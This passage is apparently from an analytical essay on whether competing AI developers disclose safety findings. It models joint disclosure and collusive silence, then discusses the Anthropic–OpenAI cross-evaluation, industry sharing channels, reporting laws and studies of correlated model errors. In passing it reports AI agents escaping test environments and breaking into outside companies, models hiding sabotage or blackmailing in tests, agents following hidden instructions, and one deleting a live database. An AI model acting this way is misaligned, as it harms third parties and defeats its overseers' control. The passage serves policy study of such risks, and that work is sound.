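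Ayres and Unkovic find the same trade-off in a simulation whose inputs were guesses collected informally from professors and students. Adding an escrow raised the average chance that a harassing professor would face investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, but lowered it by 5% for professors with a single victim. Ayres and Unkovic would also let escrow users file a direct complaint. Matches may be rare, as they were in a related scheme in Nebraska, which let litigants deposit settlement offers that took effect only if the two sides' offers overlapped. Litigants deposited 252 offers, and one case settled.

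An intermediary could reduce the harm by publishing some lone reports. Even if their discoveries were independent, the developers would be willing to report as long as a lone report had no more than a one-in-six chance of becoming public. Publishing one in six would raise the public's chance of learning about the problem from 4% to about 9%. Leaks count toward the same limit, though, so an intermediary that leaked some lone reports would have to publish fewer than one in six.

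Developers could cheat in two ways. A developer could file an invented report to expose something its rival had found. The intermediary can catch this by demanding test results that it can reproduce, and it needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same problem. A developer could also withhold a finding, which would be discovered only through an audit, an employee or a later incident.

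### A commitment made before testing

The developers could instead promise, before either has run a test, to publish whatever they find. This rules out joint silence, because neither can then withhold a finding. But the promise doesn't reduce the correlation they need. If discoveries are independent, a developer expects to lose 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 by making the promise. It expects to gain only if *r* is above 0.6, as before.

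If the developers' discoveries aren't correlated enough, the agreement needs something more. The developers could agree to run the same tests on both models, which would make discoveries more correlated if the models share risks. Or the agreement could require each developer to show its findings to the other before publication. If the other confirmed the flaw in its own model, both would have something to disclose. Regulators and customers might also trust a clean result more when it comes from a developer that had promised to publish a bad one. If this trust were worth at least 0.4 a round to each developer, both would sign even if their discoveries were unrelated.

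Each will also want its promise to bind only if the other's does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that in a prisoner's dilemma, no unconditional promise by one player leads to cooperation, but promises conditional on the other's promise can help. It adds that these mechanisms require players to reveal their commitment strategies or their models' source code, which may be impractical. Two companies can sign a contract instead, but each must be able to check what the other will test and publish.

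The obvious way to cheat is to run the tests early in private, then leave the ones that produced bad results off the agreed list. An outsider could detect this by inspecting logs of every test run. A high correlation would also make cheating easier to detect. If an honest B running the same tests would match each of A's findings 90% of the time, and misses were independent, it would fail to match three in a row only 1 time in 1,000. At the 60% threshold, it would do so 6.4% of the time, so three misses would be weak evidence of cheating.

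### Repeated dealings

Two developers that expect to keep finding problems might each disclose now so that the other will disclose later. But repetition lowers the required correlation only if they gain something from each other's disclosures. Otherwise, a policy of disclosing loses 0.4 a round on average and is not worth preserving.

Suppose a developer that has missed a problem gains 4 when its rival discloses it, because it can then fix its own model. With independent discoveries, this happens in 16% of rounds and is worth 0.64 per round on average. After subtracting the average loss of 0.4 from disclosing its own findings, each developer is 0.24 better off per round than under silence. But a developer that holds a finding loses 2 on average by disclosing it in the current round. If hiding were always detected and ended the arrangement for good, the developers would keep disclosing only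 if they valued the next round at least 89% as much as the current one. If hiding were detected only half the time, that threshold would rise to 94%.

How well such arrangements work therefore depends on what each developer can observe about the other. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models the sharing of security information between firms as a repeated game in which each firm may have only its own private impression of whether the others are disclosing. Without a signal that everyone sees, the firms have no common basis for deciding when to punish nondisclosure. The paper applies an earlier theorem to show that sufficiently patient firms can still sustain cooperation if they communicate what they observe. Two developers could do this by regularly stating whether each thinks the other is withholding findings. An accusation would be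 more useful if an evaluator could check it.

### Would rivals tell each other the truth?

A developer could create the correlation it needs by telling its rival what it has found. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether competing firms want to share what they know about demand or costs. Most of this work assumes that firms decide whether to share before they learn anything, and that they cannot lie.

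*Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) studies firms that each receive a private signal about demand, decide how much of it to reveal, and then choose how much to produce. In the only equilibrium, they share nothing, no matter how correlated their signals are. Vives (1984) also found that firms choosing quantities of competing products keep demand information private, but that firms choosing prices share it.

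An example shows why firms that choose quantities don't share information. Suppose two firms, A and B, produce at no cost, and the price equals the level of demand minus their total output. Demand is 6 or 12 with equal probability, and only A knows which. If A says nothing, B produces 3 units, while A produces 1.5 units when demand is weak and 4.5 when it is strong, and earns 11.25 on average. If A always tells B, each firm produces 2 units when demand is weak and 4 when it is strong, and A earns only 10 on average. Sharing raises B's average profit from 9 to 10, but A loses more than B gains. A loses because an informed B expands exactly when expansion is most profitable for A.

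But A's incentive to disclose depends on whether the news is good or bad, which the average doesn't show. When demand is weak, A earns 4 if B knows and 2.25 if B doesn't, because B cuts its output when it knows. A developer with bad news about a shared technique may likewise want its rival to hear about it.

Raith (1996) brought nearly all the earlier models into a single framework. In *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri explain his results by two effects of sharing. When rivals learn more about the sharing firm's situation, that firm always gains on average. When rivals learn more about their own situations, the sharing firm gains if each firm responds to an increase in the other's action by increasing its own, as with prices, and loses if each responds by decreasing its own, as with quantities. If the same holds for AI developers, a rule of sharing findings that concern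 only one's own model would benefit the sharing developer on average, while sharing findings about a common hazard would benefit it only if caution by one developer encouraged caution by the other.

Information exchange is easier when a firm that reveals nothing also receives nothing. Kirby (1988) shows that trade associations can work this way without necessarily serving collusion. In Raith's framework, when firms choose quantities and face a common uncertainty, pooling information raises their profits if their products are different enough. With two firms, the effect of the rival's output on a firm's price must be less than two-thirds of the effect of the firm's own output. With three firms, it must be less than half.

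All these results assume that the firms can't lie. *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2012) drops this assumption for firms that know their own costs. A firm always wants to appear to have low costs so that its rival will produce less. A single round of announcements therefore conveys nothing, unless some firms' costs are so high that they would never produce. A developer might similarly tell its rival that its next model had passed every test and was ready for release.

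Goltsman and Pavlov show that an intermediary can get firms to report honestly without checking their reports. In their example, each firm has either low or high costs and reports privately to the intermediary, which makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A firm that falsely reports low costs still gets its rival to produce less, but no longer learns what the rival will do. With their formulas, if each firm has a 70% chance of low costs and can produce at most 0.9 units, an honest high-cost firm earns 0.035. Lying would earn it 0.069 if the firms announced their costs to each other, but 0.032 through the intermediary. The scheme works only if firms value the information enough, and at the same capacity it fails when the chance of low costs is below about 63%.

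Rivals can also be honest when neither can get much further alone. In the model in *Conversations among Competitors* (Stein 2008), a player can have a new insight only by building on the other's last idea, so each tells the truth to keep the conversation going. Two safety teams trying to understand how an attack works might be in this position. But in this model more valuable ideas tend to stay within small groups, so the teams might not share the finished result more widely.

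Differences in skill make sharing even harder. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2024) studies two competing firms that predict, for example, which borrowers will repay. The firms know how accurate both prediction models are, but not how correlated the models are. If the models are equally accurate, sharing everything is best for both firms. If one is more accurate and a wrong prediction costs as much as a right one earns, the stronger firm refuses to share, because sharing would bring its rival up to its level. Under some other conditions, the best contract has the firms share their predictions for past cases but not new ones, which shows them how correlated their models are. Developers could likewise compare old findings to estimate their correlation without exposing current ones, but whether this could establish a correlation of 0.5 depends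 on how many old findings they have.

### Agreeing to keep quiet

The arrangements that help two developers disclose together can also help them hide what they find. A developer that shows its rival a finding before publication gives the rival a chance to argue for silence, and an intermediary that holds back reports from only one developer keeps some findings hidden for them. Coordination matters most to developers that would otherwise expose each other. Suppose both hold a finding about a shared technique. If only one publishes, it gains 1 by looking honest and its silent rival loses 3. If both publish, each loses 1. Without coordination, each publishes, but both would be better off if neither did.

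The developers can sustain this silence if new findings of the same kind keep arriving. A developer that breaks it by publishing gains 1 once, then loses 1 in every later round because both developers publish from then on. Silence is therefore stable if each developer values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. Breaches of silence are also easy to detect because everyone can see a publication, whereas a broken promise to disclose may never be discovered.

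Goltsman and Pavlov note that competition authorities worry more about firms exchanging individual data than totals, because individual data reveal who broke a collusive agreement. A regulator could apply the same idea by accepting findings in confidence and publishing them without naming the source. This works badly if only the two developers could have supplied a finding, because the one that didn't would know the other did. It works better if employees, outside evaluators or academic researchers could also have supplied it, because then neither developer can be sure the other broke the agreement.

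## What have developers disclosed, together and separately?

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed findings together, each publishing the results of its tests on the other's models. In July 2026 they disclosed separately, nine days apart, that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These cases illustrate coordinated and uncoordinated disclosure, but the findings also differed in how much they could hurt the companies and in who else already knew about them.

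### Testing each other's models

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) in June and early July 2025. Anthropic ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI (2025) ran different tests on those two Claude models. All the models were already public, and each company turned off some external safety filters for the other. The companies exchanged results in advance to avoid serious misunderstandings, then published separate reports on August 27.

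Both companies wanted to know what a model would try to do in a difficult situation, not how often such situations arise. Anthropic mainly used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with each company's models, and another AI model then scored those conversations. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether the Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and whether they made up facts.

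| Result | Anthropic's report | OpenAI's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good for the company tested | On most tests o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best public models | Claude models were the best at following the operator's instructions when a user contradicted them |
| Bad for the company tested | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with simulated requests about drugs, bombs and attacks | Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |
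| Bad for the tester | Claude models were better at hiding sabotage, and Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models most prone to endorsing delusions | o3 and o4-mini refused fewer questions but made up more answers |

In the licence race, competing developers reveal which model is safer. The cross-tests exposed faults in both companies' models, but neither company claimed to have shown whose were safer. Both said an exact comparison would be unfair because they knew their own models better and had more access to them. For example, Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference in hidden sabotage to a test set-up that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

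Each developer was also better prepared to find faults in its own models than in its rival's. Anthropic had designed some scenarios around problems it knew Claude had. OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had got particular OpenAI models to misbehave. Tests like these can easily miss a fault that only the rival's models have. Anthropic also couldn't use any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. The setting was therefore not Blackwell-connected, so the agreement may have revealed more than competition would have.

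But either company could have done much of this alone. Anthropic had included OpenAI's models in a separate study of blackmail and similar behaviour. In that study, o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, under conditions that Anthropic had modified for those two models. The agreement added the relaxed filters and a common publication date, so neither company had to face bad news alone.

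The timing also made the findings less damaging to publish. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier and said it was much better in several of the areas where Anthropic had found problems. Anthropic had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and reported significant progress on misuse. A company that agrees to expose faults in a model it has just improved on might refuse to do so for one it is about to launch.

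Anthropic expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. It saw more promise in publishing its tests for anyone to run. OpenAI concluded that standard testing tools would make the exercise easier to repeat, and that independent evaluators were especially useful for this. Shared tests would take less work, but if both companies relied on them, they would tend to miss the same faults.

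### Telling rivals but not the public

Developers can also share findings only with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs a channel for this. Its executive director told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all of its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

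A company might hesitate to tell a rival about a dangerous capability because the rival could use the information to catch up. The agreement addresses this by limiting how the recipient can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, evaluating safety and planning responses to incidents, but not publication. If B learns of a flaw from A through this channel, B can fix its own model but apparently can't tell customers what A found.

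The channel makes the companies' discoveries more correlated. As in the earlier examples, this could make each company more willing to disclose alongside its rival, but it could also make silence from both look less suspicious.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but doesn't say how many findings members have shared. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether or how the Forum enforces it. Developers have sometimes combined private sharing with publication. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

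The Forum also argues that taking part should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would share less with each other if it did. It considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and other early warning signs. Companies would probably share less if everything they shared went to a regulator. But the Forum's members benefit from this arrangement, and under it the public would learn about a near miss only if a company chose to publish it.

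### A government clearinghouse

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a reporting channel that would include the government. Developers and outside researchers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities to a coordinator, ideally a government office designated by Congress. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that could act on them. In one of the proposal's examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI developers use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure.

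The clearinghouse would coordinate disclosure in the computer-security sense, which doesn't require the two developers to make a joint choice. Its coordinator can act on a report from a single company, whereas the intermediary in the previous section publishes only matching reports. The clearinghouse would therefore work even if the developers' discoveries were unrelated.

It would still depend on companies being willing to report. O'Brien and colleagues found that several kinds of finder had reasons not to tell the government what they knew. They also warned that a vague definition of a dangerous capability could lead some companies to report too much, to avoid liability for leaving something out, and others to report too little, for fear that a report would fall outside the law's protections.

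The proposal was meant to build on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Forum opened its private channel two months later. The channel covers many of the same capabilities but sends findings to companies rather than a government office. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it might share with governments.

### The break-ins of 2026

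In July 2026 several findings came out without any known agreement between the developers. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI then revealed its agents had also entered Modal Labs, another outside company.

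| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed | What was already public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An attack on its systems | |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its agents had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face and Modal Labs | Hugging Face's announcement |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April | OpenAI's disclosure |
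| Early September | Anthropic | A fourth incident | Anthropic's first three |

OpenAI went public a day after tracing the attack to its agents. By then silence was risky, because Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and had good reason to find out by whom. We can't tell from this quick disclosure whether OpenAI would have disclosed as quickly, or at all, if nobody had noticed the attack.

Anthropic's disclosure nine days later is even harder to interpret. Anthropic may have found it easier to admit to a problem once OpenAI had admitted to a similar one. In the previous section's example, a developer whose rival has already disclosed does better by disclosing too, even if their discoveries are uncorrelated. OpenAI's news may instead have led Anthropic to search its own records and find incidents it had missed, which would have changed what Anthropic knew rather than what it was willing to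 say. Anthropic may also have been investigating already and finished at about that time.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing when Anthropic's staff first learned of each incident. The first explanation would look much stronger if they had known since April, and the second if they found out in late July. A useful incident report would therefore give separate dates for the incident, its discovery, the notice to the victim and the publication. It would also identify who designed and ran the test, since two companies that use the same outside evaluator can have the same accident for the same reason.

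Break-ins are also unusually hard to hide because they have victims, whereas nobody outside the company will notice if a model deceives its developer during training. The 2026 record therefore probably makes the companies look more forthcoming about findings in general than they are, though we can't say by how much without knowing what they haven't disclosed.

Some disclosures that year did not involve a victim. Axios reports that on April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On June 4 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a coordinated way to pause development. Customers and investors could also learn from these warnings how capable Claude was, so they are weak evidence that a company will volunteer news that only makes it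 look bad.

Neither company seems to have followed a fixed rule on when to publish. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that OpenAI has no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, though he would like one, and that other companies don't either. A company without such a policy decides case by case after it knows the result, so the game is one of verifiable disclosure rather than Bayesian persuasion.

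Developers had made narrower promises before. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it "aims to" share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated material risk. These promises concerned a model's capabilities, and neither company promised to tell the public about accidents during testing.

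### Ways to keep a finding from coming out

Withholding a report is one of many ways a company can keep people from learning about a risk. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025) sorts these practices into four types, drawing on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. A company can influence what research gets done, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging the risk.

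The models above cover some of these better than others. Influencing research corresponds to choosing a test, or choosing not to look, and controlling who sees the results corresponds to the developer's choice in verifiable disclosure. A company that avoids acknowledging a risk, for instance by never writing it down, can more plausibly claim to have found nothing. But the models barely cover attacks on the credibility of evidence, because they assume that the regulator knows how reliable each test is. If A could persuade the regulator to distrust B's tests, it could undo some of the effect of B's disclosures, and competition would reveal less than the theorems suggest.

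Ezell and Bucknall argue from incentives and from other industries, which doesn't show that AI developers do these things. They discuss seven kinds of remedy:

- better scientific oversight
- changes to liability and immunity
- risk assessment by outsiders
- limits on confidentiality
- protection for people who report risks
- wider legal privileges
- compulsory experiments

Some of these could conflict. Limiting confidentiality makes it harder to hide a finding, while a wider legal privilege could encourage a company to investigate by letting it keep the results private. A regulator that wants both more testing and more publication may have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

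### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

Penalties for hiding a finding generally encourage a developer to publish more, and the effect is stronger when there is a second developer. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, creates such a penalty. As enacted, it requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company earning billions.

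The law also defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, so some break-ins during tests could fall outside the definition. The public has no right to see the individual reports, so the state may know about an incident that customers and rivals don't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under both laws, the reports go to the authorities rather than the public.

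A federal law could replace the state rules, but Congress had not passed one by the start of December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline on November 19 under which more protective state laws would survive.

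The bill's future depends on the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the rewritten version would expand incident reporting and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The prospect of a subpoena could make it riskier for companies to stay silent even before any bill passes.

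Employees can also make a finding harder to keep secret. California's law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to their managers or the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Suppose that 50 employees know of a finding and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it outside the company. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If a second company with 50 informed employees has agreed to keep the same secret, the chance drops to about 13%. Whistleblower protection may therefore be most useful when two developers have agreed to stay silent.

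### Outside evaluators and voluntary promises

Developers have also promised access to outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to AI labs. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling this "a great idea" and promising to do the same. An evaluator with such access could see a bad result before the company decides how to respond. As with any outside evaluator, though, the arrangement commits the company to disclosure only if the company can't veto publication.

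On September 29, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that tech companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits.

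The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also planned a body to set common standards without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body could require each company to publish a fixed set of results, which would be close to the commitment before testing described in the previous section. It could also choose tests that its members expect to pass. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules rather than replace them.

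### Competition law

InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that coordination between the big AI labs could count as restricting output, which American competition law forbids. This applies most clearly to an agreement to slow development. An agreement to publish test results doesn't restrict output by itself, though a company might delay a model because of the results.

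Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how seriously antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption for safety work. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and didn't need an exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has argued that the leading labs could use calls for stricter safety to write the rules for everyone else.

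Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, a much narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data.

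Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. At the start of December, Congress was still arguing over the final bill's contents, so developers could not yet rely on the exemption.

Such an exemption would make it safer for two developers to tell each other what they have found, but it would not require them to tell anyone else. Congress could instead protect only exchanges that the companies also report to a regulator. If the Forum is right, the companies would then share less with each other, and Congress would have to decide whether keeping the regulator informed was worth that loss.

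## Can the correlation be measured?

Anyone with access to two released models can measure how often they fail the same tests, and several studies have found that models from different companies fail together much more often than they would by chance. It is harder to measure how often two developers discover the same problem, which is what matters for coordinated disclosure. That requires both companies' private lists of findings, which are probably too short to give a precise answer.

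### What data each correlation needs

Measuring correlated risks requires running the same tests on both models and recording each model's result on each test. Overall failure rates aren't enough, because two models that each fail 10% of the tests may fail exactly the same ones or have no failures in common. Anthropic's half of the 2025 cross-tests produced such paired results, but only for models that are now old.

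Correlated test errors are harder to measure, because an error is visible only to someone who knows the right answer. One option is to plant known flaws in a model and have both safety teams look for them. Suppose each team misses 30 of 100 planted flaws. If their misses are independent, about 9 flaws will escape both teams. If 15 do, the correlation is about 0.29, which is enough to rule out independence. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or the teams may miss them for different reasons.

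Measuring the correlation between the two developers' discoveries requires a complete list of what each has found, with dates and sources. Even complete lists don't determine the correlation, because they leave out the problems that neither developer has found. Suppose A and B have ten findings each and share six. The correlation is 0.5 if there are 50 problems in all, 0.2 if there are 20, and −0.4 if there are only 14, in which case A and B together have found every problem.

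A developer deciding whether to disclose can avoid this difficulty because it needs only the sharing rate, the probability that its rival also holds a finding the developer holds. The two lists give an estimate of 0.6 for this rate, whatever the total.

### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

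When two models both got a question wrong, they agreed more often if the same company had made them, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models agreed more, even if they came from different companies. Because the measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, it does not show how often both are wrong.

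In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) take the agreement between two models, subtract the agreement their accuracy alone would produce, and divide by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

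Newer models also tend to get the same questions wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of standard tests, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 across companies. On a harder test, these figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Studies of other tasks mostly agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gave missions to pairs of AI agents. Even when the agents ran on models from different vendors, the odds that one failed were at least 18 times higher if the other had failed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation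 of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates, and could not show that models of the same family were more alike than others.

The trend towards more similar mistakes may not hold for every task, though. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models failed in more distinct ways when writing programs. On its scale, models that failed independently would score 0. The most similar pair of models, both weak, scored 2.40. The least similar pair scored 0.80, so even those two failed together more often than independent models would.

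These results suggest that a regulator shouldn't assume two models fail independently just because different companies built them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and gives some likely reasons. Vendors train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and evaluate their models with the same test suites.

### Is question difficulty a kind of correlation?

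Models may also fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each AI model an ability. After they accounted for these, the remaining correlation was substantially smaller, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

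But the method estimates difficulty from the same AI models whose similarity it is meant to measure. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The similarity reappeared as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough statistical model can explain away any correlation. They concluded that some real dependence remains on the leaderboard made up mostly of open models, because those models cluster by origin. They could not tell whether any remains on the other leaderboard.

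Whether a regulator should count difficulty as correlation depends on whether it can tell easy hazards from hard ones. Suppose that half of all hazards are easy to detect and each developer's test misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each test misses 50%. Within each half, the tests' errors are independent. Overall, 13% of hazards escape both tests. Independent errors at the average miss rate of 30% would give 9%, so the correlation between the tests' errors is 0.19. If the regulator can't tell which hazards are easy, it should use 13% as the probability that both tests miss a hazard. If it can, it should treat the tests as independent and use 1% for easy hazards and 25% for hard ones.

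### From benchmark errors to safety risks

Shared errors on exam questions are weak evidence of shared safety risks. A wrong exam answer usually reflects a gap in a model's knowledge, while a safety failure often reflects how the model was trained to behave. Each company does that training in its own way and adds its own filters. Some wrong answers are also plausible enough to mislead every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer. A mistake in the answer key can also make models appear to share errors, since good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

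Benchmarks also measure models rather than safety teams, so even a perfect estimate of how often models fail together would not show how often developers discover the same things.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on safety in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt reported accidents and attacks involving AI agents as offline simulations. In one accident, a coding agent had deleted a company's live database. They ran five models from four companies three times in each of the 108 simulations. Nearly all the simulations also had a control version without the suspected hazard, in which models caused harm at most 1% of the time.

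All five models caused harm at least once in 18 of the simulations, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. If the models had caused harm independently of each other, all five would have done so in at most about 2 simulations, even assuming that four of the five did in each of those 39. Differences between simulations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between models explained 2%.

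The overall figures hide large differences between types of hazard. The table gives the share of runs in which each model caused harm.

| Cause of the harm | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious or altered add-on | 62% | 49% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
| Too much unchecked authority | 29% | 32% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
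| Action on the wrong target | 18% | 21% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Instructions hidden in outside text | 0% | 7% | 9% | 28% | 22% |
| Disregard of the user's instructions | 23% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 23% |

Every model was vulnerable to malicious add-ons, but the two OpenAI models never disregarded an explicit instruction and Claude never followed hidden instructions. A regulator would therefore need a separate estimate for each type of hazard. It should worry more about B's model after a finding about add-ons in A's model than after one about hidden instructions.

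These simulations cover only reported accidents, so they don't represent all the risks that models share. Three runs are also too few to show that a model is safe, because a model that causes no harm in three runs could still have a true rate of harm as high as 56%.

### How much can a few findings show?

Discovery is even harder to measure because a developer may make only a handful of serious findings in a year. Suppose A makes ten findings and B shares six of them. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion, runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, which is too wide to show whether the true sharing rate exceeds the 0.6 that joint disclosure required in the earlier example. If each developer finds a given problem 20% of the time, as in that example, this range corresponds to correlations from 0.14 to 0.79.

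With ten findings, the interval excludes 0.6 only if B shares all ten or at most two. The interval narrows slowly as findings are added, and if B shares 60 of 100, it is still about 0.50 to 0.69. To show that the sharing rate is above 0.6, A would need about 11 findings if B shared 90% of them, but about 93 if B shared 70%.

These calculations treat each finding as independent, but findings often arrive in batches. If A's 100 findings came from 20 outside reports with five findings each, and B received either all or none of each report, then there are only 20 independent observations, and the interval widens to about 0.39 to 0.78.

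Automated tests of two models can provide far more data, but the most serious failures may be rare. Suppose each model fails 1% of 1,000 shared tests. The expected number of joint failures is 0.1 if the models fail independently and about 3 if the correlation between their failures is 0.3. The chance that both fail rises linearly with the correlation, from the square of the individual failure rate at 0 to the individual rate at 1, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) explains for two error-prone auditors.

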